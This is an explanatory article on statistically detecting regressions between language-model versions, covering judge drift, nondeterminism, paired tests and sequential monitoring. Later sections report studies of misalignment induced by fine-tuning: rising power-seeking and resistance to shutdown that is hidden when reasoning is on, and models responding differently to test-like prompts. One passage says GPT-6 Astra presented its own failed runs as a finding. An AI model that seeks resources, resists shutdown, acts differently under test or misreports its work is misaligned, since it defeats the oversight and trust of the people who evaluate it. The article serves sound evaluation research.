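On a test of 200 questions where p is 50%, the expected score falls from 100 correct answers to 75. Where p is 98%, it falls from 196 to about 193, a difference that could easily be chance. The damage is the same in both cases. Users with easy requests would still eventually notice, because their failure rate would rise by about two thirds, from 2% to 3.3%.

Some well-known benchmarks are now too easy for current models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that several models score above 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which makes them hard to tell apart. A judge's ratings can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models rate answers from GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o, and the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out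 of 10. Ratings this high leave little room to distinguish a very good answer from a slightly less thorough one.

Very hard questions can't reveal a regression, because a model that never solves a question can't get worse at it. A regression test should therefore include many questions that the old version solves some of the time.

Easy tasks are still worth keeping in a regression test. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, it dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. That makes sense for a test that tracks progress, but in a regression test, a solved task can reveal severe damage with little effort. Passing it once is weak evidence about smaller losses, and running it many times would be more informative because it would give a failure rate.

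### Tasks unlike the work

A benchmark can be hard enough and still measure the wrong things. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models that attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round of this testing, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score was the share of criteria met, using those Epoch applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. It adds that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

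A benchmark question normally comes with its set-up already done and one answer to find, so a model has no opportunity to make mistakes in setting up an experiment or interpreting the results. GPT-6 Astra made both kinds of mistake when it had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues also note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind.

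The average scores are a rough guide to which model is better, because that round had only 11 tasks. Two tasks on which one model met every criterion and the other met none could produce an 18-point difference. An average over practical tasks can also hide a weakness, even in a larger test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, used 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly in software engineering, so the overall result could mislead a team that wants a model for programming, just as a benchmark index could.

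Both tests compare models from different companies, not successive versions of one model. But if a model can lead a benchmark index and fall short of an employer's standard, a new version could match its predecessor's benchmark scores while doing worse at a particular job. The best protection is a small set of tasks from that job, done with the real files and tools and graded by the criteria the organisation would apply to a person. Hong and colleagues say this takes more effort than most standard benchmarks, so it may be practical only before major upgrades.

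### When the judge changes

A judge is a language model too, and its provider may update or withdraw it between two tests. Suppose a team graded its old version's answers with judge J₁ last year and grades the new version's answers with judge J₂ today. The apparent change in quality is:

J₂(new) − J₁(old) = [J₂(new) − J₂(old)] + [J₂(old) − J₁(old)]

The first bracket is the difference between the versions, as scored by the current judge. The second is the difference between the two judges' scores for the same old answers, which doesn't depend on the new version. This second difference can be large enough to matter. In Potraghloo and colleagues' results, GPT-4o-mini gave Mistral's unrestricted answers an average of 8.67, and GPT-4o gave them 8.28. A team that switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o would see a 4.5% drop even if the model had not changed.

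Side-by-side grading doesn't fully solve this, because judges also differ in how heavily they penalize the weaker answer. Under the eight bans, Qwen-2.5's comprehensiveness fell by 39.9% with GPT-4o-mini as judge and by 48.1% with GPT-4o. A team that measured the same version's drop with each judge could report an 8-point regression that came entirely from the grading.

A new judge can also reverse individual verdicts. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The judges' majority choices agreed on 76% of the pairs. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.51:

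κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these judges were about halfway between the two. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and judges would probably agree more often about an obvious loss of quality. In a smaller test on ten questions, rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases.

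The remedy is to store the old version's answers and regrade them alongside the new ones, using the same judge and prompt. This removes the second bracket from the equation. A dated snapshot of the judge helps for as long as the provider offers it, and a judge with downloadable weights can stay the same indefinitely. When a team has to replace its judge, it should grade one set of answers with both the old and the new one to measure how much the scores shift.

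### Prompts that look like tests

A model may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. Benchmark prompts often have recognizable features, such as a self-contained puzzle with no earlier conversation, or a strange rule that no customer would ask for. If a model answers these prompts better than ordinary ones, its score will overstate its usefulness. Comparisons between versions can also mislead, because the new version may react to these features more strongly than the old one. Its score could then rise even if it performs the same or worse in normal use.

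Prompts taken from real use make this less likely. Testers can also write each task in two forms, one like an exam question and one like a customer's message, and test both model versions on both forms. If the new version improves only on the exam-style form, users may not see the improvement.

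## Deciding whether a measured drop is real

An unchanged model can score differently on two runs of the same test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on 25,282 benchmark items with an identical command, and 331 items flipped between right and wrong. Of these, 328 were hard mathematics problems, where the model has to write out a solution. Gains and losses almost cancelled, so accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. Before calling a new version worse, a tester has to work out whether noise like this could explain the drop.

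### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Some of the noise comes from random sampling. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, repeats the draws. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not control small numerical differences in the probabilities.

Those differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. If the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in a sum can swap their order, and the model then generates the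 rest of the answer from different text.

The order of addition depends partly on how many requests other users are sending. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

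Software that always adds numbers in the same order made all 1,000 answers identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, it raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode now available in the open-source engine SGLang, but hosted endpoints do not guarantee identical answers, according to *GYROval* (2026).

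Hardware and batch size can also change a model's score, even at temperature zero. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at that temperature on 12 setups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of processors. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the setups, or about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Calculating in 32-bit precision almost eliminated the variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that ten identical runs of a coding agent could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

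Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, a comparison between versions would still be noisy, because an update slightly shifts the probabilities and so resolves near-ties differently. *GYROval* cites a related warning from Evan Miller, who has written on the statistics of model evaluation, that temperature zero can increase variance. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0, which raises the variance to 1/4. Averaging over repeated runs cannot reduce it. Some current models also don't accept this setting. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock service rejects it for Claude Opus 4.8.

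### Comparing the versions item by item

McNemar's test, which Lee and colleagues used to compare output formats, deals with this noise by looking only at flips. Kübler and colleagues adapted it to detect drops in accuracy. Take an invented example in which two versions answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 700 | 65 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 200 |

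Accuracy falls from 76.5% to 73.5%. The difference comes entirely from the 65 losses and 35 gains, because the other 900 questions have the same result in both versions.

If the two versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. This also holds when the flips come from random variation between runs, since neither run has an advantage. Write b for the number of losses, c for the number of gains and n = b + c for all flips. The one-sided p-value is the probability of at least b heads in n tosses:

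p = Σ_{k=b}^{n} C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of n. For 65 losses in 100 flips, p is about 0.002, which means two equally good versions would produce such a lopsided result about twice in a thousand tests.

A tester who treated the two scores as independent would get a much weaker result. The variance of the difference would then be the sum of the two separate variances:

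(0.765 × 0.235 + 0.735 × 0.265) / 1,000

The standard error of the drop, the square root of its variance, is 1.9 points. The 3-point drop is 1.55 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p of about 0.06 and would usually count as inconclusive.

But the scores are not independent, because both versions answered the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise, and the difference between them hardly changes. To find the right variance, give each loss a value of 1, each gain −1 and everything else 0. The average of these values is the drop in accuracy. With P_b and P_c as the probabilities of a loss and a gain, its variance is:

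Var(drop) = [P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)²] / N

In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.0 point, about half the earlier figure. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1 to 5 points, which is more useful than the p-value to a team deciding whether the loss matters.

The tester has to decide to look for a drop before seeing the results, because choosing the direction afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms. The p-value is not the probability that the update is harmless. A high p-value does not show that the versions are equally good, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To show that any drop is acceptably small, the tester needs an equivalence bound.

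### How many items a test needs

Under the assumption of no real change, the variance of the drop simplifies to f / N, where f is the flip rate, the share of items that flip in either direction. Using a normal approximation, Kübler and colleagues derive the probability that a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a true drop:

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − drop × √(N / f))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For 80% power, drop × √(N / f) has to equal 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49. Squaring and rearranging gives:

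N ≈ 6.2 × f / drop²

If 10% of items change result between the two runs, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 690 items and detecting a 1-point drop takes about 6,200. The number of items needed quadruples each time the drop to be detected is halved.

The same formula gives the minimum detectable drop, 2.49 × √(f / N). For 200 items, about the size of the science test that Lee and colleagues used, the minimum is 5.6 points if 10% of items flip and 9.6 points if 30% do. So a test this small would miss many losses that users might care about.

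The flip rate is unknown before the test, but a small pilot can estimate it. For a given drop, more flips make the test less sensitive, because the extra flips are split equally between the two directions and add only noise. Long written answers tend to flip more than multiple-choice ones, so tests that use them need more items or several runs of each item.

### What the test found in compressed models

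Kübler and colleagues applied the test to models compressed to make them cheaper to run. They used six benchmarks, covering reasoning, science, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but left out mathematics for Llama-3.3-70B because the scoring software could not read its answers. The table shows five of their comparisons between compressed models and the 16-bit originals. The cache is the model's stored record of the text so far.

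| Comparison | Losses | Gains | Flip rate (%) | Drop (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same model run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 485 | 362 | 4.2 | 0.61 | 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

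Kübler and colleagues found no significant drop when they changed the processors or the serving software without compressing the 8B model, although flip rates reached 2.8%. Compressing the weights to 4 bits lowered accuracy significantly in all three models they tried. Llama 70B's accuracy fell by 39 points, but the drop was much smaller with different serving software, so they suspect a bug. The test can establish that accuracy fell, but finding the cause takes other evidence.

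The 0.29-point drop is the paper's headline result. Kübler and colleagues write that they can "confidently" attribute drops of this size to real degradation. That seems too strong for this case. With 20,282 items and a 4.2% flip rate, the test would detect a true drop of 0.29 points only about 65% of the time. The p-value also depends on how they combined the benchmarks, which they did in three ways:

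- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and treats them as one large test. It works best when the damage is spread evenly. For this drop, p = 0.025.
- The max drop test calculates (b − c) / √(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the largest value. It then compares this value with the largest ones from thousands of simulated coin-toss experiments. It works best when one benchmark suffers. Here p = 0.046.
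- Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' separate p-values into −2 Σ ln pᵢ, which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom for T benchmarks if nothing has changed. Its sensitivity is usually between that of the other two. Here p = 0.076.

The choice of test matters more when the losses are concentrated. An 8B model with 8-bit weights had 577 losses and 549 gains overall, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. On graduate-level science questions alone, it had 17 losses and 4 gains, and the max drop test gave p = 0.014. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%. This catches more kinds of damage but guarantees only a false alarm rate of at most 15%. The rate in their simulations was lower. A tester who wants a 5% guarantee should choose one test in advance.

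They also advise removing items that are unlikely to flip, since those items cost money to run and contribute nothing to the test. To find these items, they ran the original 8B model ten times on 12,032 knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3. Dropping the questions whose result never changed removed almost half the set but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

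Leaving out questions that the old version always solved is a good way to save money when testing many compressed copies of one model. It is riskier for a new version with different training, which might fail some of those questions.

### The dispute over flips and accuracy

Kübler and colleagues were partly responding to Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that accuracy is a poor way to judge compressed models. Dutta's team found that most compression methods changed accuracy on seven benchmarks by 2 points or less, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They proposed reporting flips to measure how much a compressed model differs from the original.

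They also explained that the flips balance out because models tend to be more certain when they are right, so compression changes a smaller share of their correct answers than of their incorrect ones. In Llama-2-70B with one 4-bit method, 5.0% of correct answers on a general knowledge test changed, compared with 13.2% of incorrect ones. Some of the changed incorrect answers moved to another wrong option, but enough became correct to make up for the losses.

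Their evidence that flips matter to users comes from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rated the models' written answers. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression with that same 4-bit method and 7.02 after, although its accuracy on the knowledge test had changed by less than a point. They read the answers and found new errors in physics and a story that did not begin with the sentence the user had specified.

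The ratings are less convincing than the examples. One compressed version of the 13B model scored 0.35 points higher than the original, and Dutta and colleagues attributed such gains to noise in GPT-4's ratings. Noise of that size could also explain much of the 0.41-point loss in the larger model. All six compressed versions of the larger model scored below the original, but they were all compared with the same baseline score, which may have been high by chance.

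Kübler and colleagues object that flips also happen when nobody has changed the model, and that no natural threshold separates harmless flips from harmful ones. Their results support this. The 8B model had almost the same flip rate with 8-bit floating point as with an 8-bit cache, but only the cache lowered its accuracy. The 70B model with 8-bit integers had half as many flips but clearly lost accuracy.

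However, the rule they tested, which flags a model once 5% of its answers flip, is their own interpretation of a descriptive remark. Dutta and colleagues call flips "only a warning" that behaviour differs. Unchanged benchmark accuracy also cannot show that the 8-bit floating-point model still writes equally good essays.

For detecting a regression, Kübler and colleagues have the better argument, because a flip count does not separate losses from gains. Flip counts are more useful to a provider who wants to replace a model without users noticing any change, and subtracting the noise makes them more informative. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and changes of batch or serving software. By that standard, 8-bit floating point did change the 8B model's behaviour, but equally in both directions.

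### Scores on a scale and items that belong together

The paired approach also works for ratings, which makes it possible to test Dutta and colleagues' concern about written answers directly. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. For each item, the software takes the difference between the two versions' scores and reverses its sign at random, as if someone had swapped the labels "old" and "new". It repeats this m times and counts the r cases in which the average drop is at least as large as the real one:

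p = (r + 1) / (m + 1)

Turning scores into passes and fails loses information. When Kübler and colleagues compared the 8B model's answers with reference answers, 4-bit weights lowered the average similarity score from 59.2% to 55.3%. The permutation test on these scores gave p = 0.00001, but converting them to passes and fails with a 50% pass mark gave p = 0.042.

All these tests assume that the items are independent, which repeated runs of one question are not. Suppose a test has 12 losses and 8 gains, which gives p = 0.25. If the tester runs it ten times, gets the same results each time and counts every run as a new item, the totals become 120 and 80 and p falls to about 0.003, although the tester has learned nothing about other questions. Averaging the runs of each question and applying the permutation test to the averages avoids this error. Repeated runs still help, because averaging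 reduces the noise in each question's score.

Different questions can be related too, for example when five of them concern the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may fail all five. If groups have m items each and the differences between versions have a correlation of ρ within a group, the variance of the average drop grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

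If the 1,000 questions in the invented example came from 200 passages, with five questions each and a within-passage correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2. The test would then be as informative as one with about 455 independent questions, and the p-value would rise from 0.002 to about 0.02. In a permutation test, the tester can account for the grouping by flipping the signs of each group as a unit. Paraphrases of one prompt and turns of one conversation need the same treatment.

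### Many comparisons at once

Testing more slices and prompt conditions raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real change in any of them, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For example, in Kübler and colleagues' data, the 8B model with 8-bit floating point had 424 losses and 377 gains in mathematics, which gives a p of about 0.05 for that benchmark alone. The max drop test, which accounts for mathematics being the worst of six benchmarks, gives a p of 0.28.

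Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, recommends the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th one with:

α / (m − j + 1)

The tester checks the p-values from smallest to largest and counts each comparison as a regression until one p-value exceeds its limit. For four slices with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first two slices count as regressions. This procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below α, even if the slices overlap.

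Applying the correction to the pooled p-values of all 13 compressed models in Kübler and colleagues' main results leaves six drops significant, but not the 0.29-point drop, whose p-value of 0.025 exceeds its limit of 0.007. A company that planned to use only the model and cache that produced this drop would have no reason to correct for the other 12 models. But the result is weak evidence that the method can reliably detect drops of 0.3 points.

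The correction also makes real losses harder to find, so a tester should keep the list of formal comparisons short.

### Checking the results as they arrive

Testers often want to stop early because the new version is obviously worse or because each run is expensive. Repeatedly checking a standard test and stopping at the first p-value below 5% raises the false-alarm rate above 5%. With ten evenly spaced checks of a two-sided test, the rate is about 19%.

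Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Bhardwaj adapts for agents, allows a check after every result. The tester specifies in advance how large a regression to look for, then keeps a running total:

Λ = Σ log(probability of the result if the model has regressed / probability if it has not)

With a false alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, testing stops with a verdict of regression when Λ reaches log((1 − β) / α). It stops with a verdict of no regression when Λ falls to log(β / (1 − α)). Testing continues while Λ is between these limits.

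The method works well for flips. In the invented example, 65% of flips were losses, so a tester could test for a regression with 65% losses against no change, with 50%. Each loss then adds log(0.65 / 0.5) = 0.26 to the total and each gain subtracts 0.36. For α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 2.77 and −1.56. If 10% of items flip, the test would need an average of about 420 items if the regression is real and 280 if there is none, by Wald's approximation, compared with 690 for a fixed test. The items have to come in random order, because a run of questions from one difficult subject could end the test too soon.

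An e-value is more flexible, since it requires no plan for when to stop. It is a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. One way to build it is as a bet. The tester starts with 1 unit, multiplies it by 1.3 after each loss and by 0.7 after each gain. If losses and gains are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet makes no money on average. The chance that the total ever reaches a given level is limited:

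Pr[E ever reaches 1/α] ≤ α

Raising an alarm at 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however often the tester looks and however long the test runs. This is useful for a served model that someone checks every few hours. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use e-values to monitor such models in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*.

Being able to check the results at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive. For the 65 losses and 35 gains in the example, the e-value is about 97, which guarantees a p-value no higher than about 0.01. The fixed test gave a p-value of 0.002 on the same data, so it is the better choice when the tester can choose the number of items in advance and wait for all the results.

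## Calibrating a test with unchanged models and known changes

A tester can check a whole test procedure by running it on an unchanged model, where it should find no difference, and on one deliberately made worse, where it should find a drop. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did both for tests of dispositions, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests or accepts being shut down.

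Kaplan's motivating example is a study in which misaligned answers, those a safe model should not give, rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers from each version, that is a rise from 4 to 9. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent answers per version. Repeated answers to the same question do not count as independent, and one well-known misalignment test has only eight questions.

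### The questions and the scoring

Kaplan tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. The self-interest questions tested whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task does not require. The oversight questions tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets had 30 underlying questions, or stems, with six paraphrases of each. A third set had 35 harmful requests, without paraphrases, from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

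A judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sorted the answers into categories, and Kaplan decided which category counted as aligned. Hedging about extra resources and accepting a shutdown only under certain conditions both counted as misaligned. Another tester might reasonably score some of those answers differently, so a drop on this scale does not always mean the model has become more dangerous.

Every comparison paired two versions' answers to the same wording. To get a confidence interval, software drew 30 stems at random with replacement, keeping each stem's paraphrases together, and recalculated the difference. It did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The design effect was as high as 3 in some comparisons.

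### Comparing a model with itself

In the null test, each version answered every prompt twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so the expected difference between their scores is zero, even if the judge is biased. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases for self-interest, the number expected by chance, in 1 of 40 for oversight, and in none for harmful requests. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points.

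A null test measures only noise from sources that vary between its two runs, so two runs on one server cannot show how much changing the server affects the score. The unmodified Qwen's self-interest score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. A team comparing versions on different machines should therefore run the null test across machines too.

The null test can also check new software. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), an earlier paper that developed the method, applied it to speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them under a rule that leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. A drop in quality beyond the noise therefore points to a fault in the software, and the check exposed two faults during development. On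 Llama, it also showed an average drop of 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval that just excluded zero. Kaplan could not find the cause.

A test that correctly finds no difference between unchanged models can still be useless, because a judge that called every answer aligned would never find a difference. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had judges compare pairs of answers. With a strict grading prompt, Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one answer over the other in 102 pairs of identical answers. When the answers differed in quality, it chose the one labelled better in only 59% of pairs.

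### Making a model worse by a known amount

To check that the test could find a real change, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and replaced a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so the versions differed only in their share of harmful answers.

The baseline was a version trained on correct advice alone, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour. With reasoning off, training on correct advice lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points compared with the original model. With the original model as the baseline, that drop would have been wrongly attributed to the harmful advice.

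With reasoning on, training on entirely harmful advice lowered Qwen's share of aligned self-interest answers from 96.6% to 84.5%. A preliminary run had found a drop of about 18 points, but no detectable change in the average over seven dispositions. Kaplan chose self-interest for the main test because of that large drop and wrote new stems to measure it again.

Kaplan compares the method to checking a laboratory scale with known weights. The analogy is imperfect because the mass of a weight is known independently, but nobody knows how much a given share of harmful data should change a model's behaviour. The experiment shows that the test detects a change and that more harmful data generally produces a larger one, but it cannot show that a measured drop of 12 points is accurate. In the earlier paper, Kaplan used previous measurements to predict the damage from two ways of speeding up a model,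 and the actual losses were 1.6 and 1.8 times as large as predicted. Kaplan attributes the difference to harder problems and a change in how the model sampled its answers.

### Where the noise comes from

Kaplan divides the variance of a comparison into three parts:

total variance = judge's inconsistency + model's randomness + differences between questions

Scoring the same answers twice measures the variance caused by the judge's inconsistency. The null test of an unchanged model measures this variance plus the variance from the model's randomness, so subtracting the judge's variance leaves the model's. In a comparison between versions, the remaining variance arises because the update affects some questions more than others.

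For self-interest, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance and the model's randomness for 73% to 96%. Even if the judge's share were 16%, a perfectly consistent judge would narrow the confidence interval by about 8%, while doubling the number of stems would narrow it by about 29%. More answers to the same questions would help less than more stems because they average out only the model's randomness, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains.

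The judge can account for a small share of the variance and still be wrong, because a mistake it makes both times it scores an answer adds nothing to that share. In a separate test of medical advice, Kaplan's judge reliably gave correct answers the same kind of label but recognized only 77% of the answers known to be harmful.

### The smallest drop the test can find

Kaplan used two-sided tests, which look for changes in either direction, so the minimum detectable drop is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors for 80% power. The table gives it in percentage points for four of Kaplan's comparisons:

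| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful advice vs. correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful advice vs. correct advice | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct advice vs. original model | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: correct advice vs. original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The same self-interest questions can detect a much smaller drop in Qwen with reasoning on than in Llama, largely because Qwen starts with a higher rate of aligned answers. If a model gives the aligned answer with probability p, the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). This is about 0.05 for Qwen (starting rate about 95%) and 0.23 for Llama (about 63%). Detecting a 5-point drop in the noisier comparisons would take 50 to 140 stems instead of 30.

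### How large an unseen change could be

When a test finds no significant change, an equivalence bound shows how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan takes the 90% confidence interval for the change and finds the smallest range centred on zero that contains it. With reasoning on, the version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the baseline. The interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is ±2.9 points. This calculation leaves out differences between servers, which could be just as large.

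With reasoning off, the version trained on 25% harmful advice scored 4.7 points lower, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. This is not significant either, but the bound is ±9.2 points. The version had probably changed, since it gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions and the baseline gave none, so it would be a mistake to read "not significant" as "no change" here.

The bound is useful for a release decision if the team has already chosen the largest drop it will accept. Kaplan calculated these bounds after seeing the data. The earlier paper was stricter because Kaplan set its limit of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale before the main run.

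### A drop that appears when reasoning is off

The main result is an interaction between version and condition, which a crossed test can detect. The table shows the change in aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points, relative to training on correct advice alone. Llama had no versions with 25% or 50% harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
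| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At 75%, the change with reasoning on is too small to detect, but the same weights lose 30.4 points with reasoning off. The two changes differ by about 29 points. On new medical questions, the same version gave harmful advice in 2% of its answers with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

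A ceiling effect could explain part of the gap, because reasoning raised the baseline from 87.8% aligned to 96.6%, but it cannot explain why the drop nearly disappeared. Comparing odds adjusts for the different baselines. With reasoning off, the harmful training multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 5.3. The same multiplication with reasoning on would have lowered the aligned share by about 12 points, which the test would easily have detected.

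How Kaplan handled unfinished answers may explain a little of it. When the model used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, the software discarded the attempt and retried. In another experiment, the software cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, and the 75% version showed a small but detectable drop of 4.4 points.

The evidence comes from two small models that Kaplan deliberately made worse, with only one training run for most proportions of harmful data. An ordinary update may cause subtler changes. The questions also looked like tests (two judges rated them about 6 out of 7 for this), although the stems that looked most like tests did not show larger or smaller drops.

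Nobody appears to have replicated the study since it came out in October 2026, but in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar interaction in larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

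Reasoning can make a model less safe. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B, without harmful fine-tuning, gave misaligned answers to 30.2% of HarmBench's requests with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off. Testers should therefore run both settings rather than assume that one is the worst case.

### What the internal readings add

Kaplan also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the models' activations in a given layer along a direction that separates responses with a trait from responses without it. For power-seeking, the 75% version of Qwen had moved 71% as far as the version trained only on harmful advice. With reasoning off, its drop in aligned answers was also 71% as large as that version's.

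This agreement suggests that the training had changed the model even though its answers after reasoning looked normal. The evidence is limited because Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off too. They confirm the behaviour in that setting but do not show what happens inside the model when it reasons.

The readings also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content afterwards did, but it didn't make the model's answers more self-interested. An internal reading therefore needs to be compared with the effect of harmless fine-tuning before it can count as a warning. After that comparison, it may give an early warning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that an internal feature sometimes predicted misalignment before sampled answers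 revealed it.

### How much reasoning hides the change

In the experiment with fixed limits on reasoning, the 75% version scored 20.9 points below the baseline on self-interest when it did no reasoning, and 4.7 points below when it could reason for up to 256 tokens. The 256-token limit cut off the model's reasoning in most of these answers. For the version trained only on harmful advice, the same limit reduced the drop from 39.8 to 20.4 points, and longer reasoning never reduced it below 15 points.

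Kaplan tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by replacing it with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or one repeated sentence about thinking carefully. In this run, the 75% version dropped 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning, so the content clearly mattered. It is less certain whether filler helped at all, because it differed significantly from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons.

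Without reasoning, the 75% version dropped by 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points in the three experiments, even though the weights and the prompt format were the same. The drop is large every time, but its exact size is less certain than the main result suggests.

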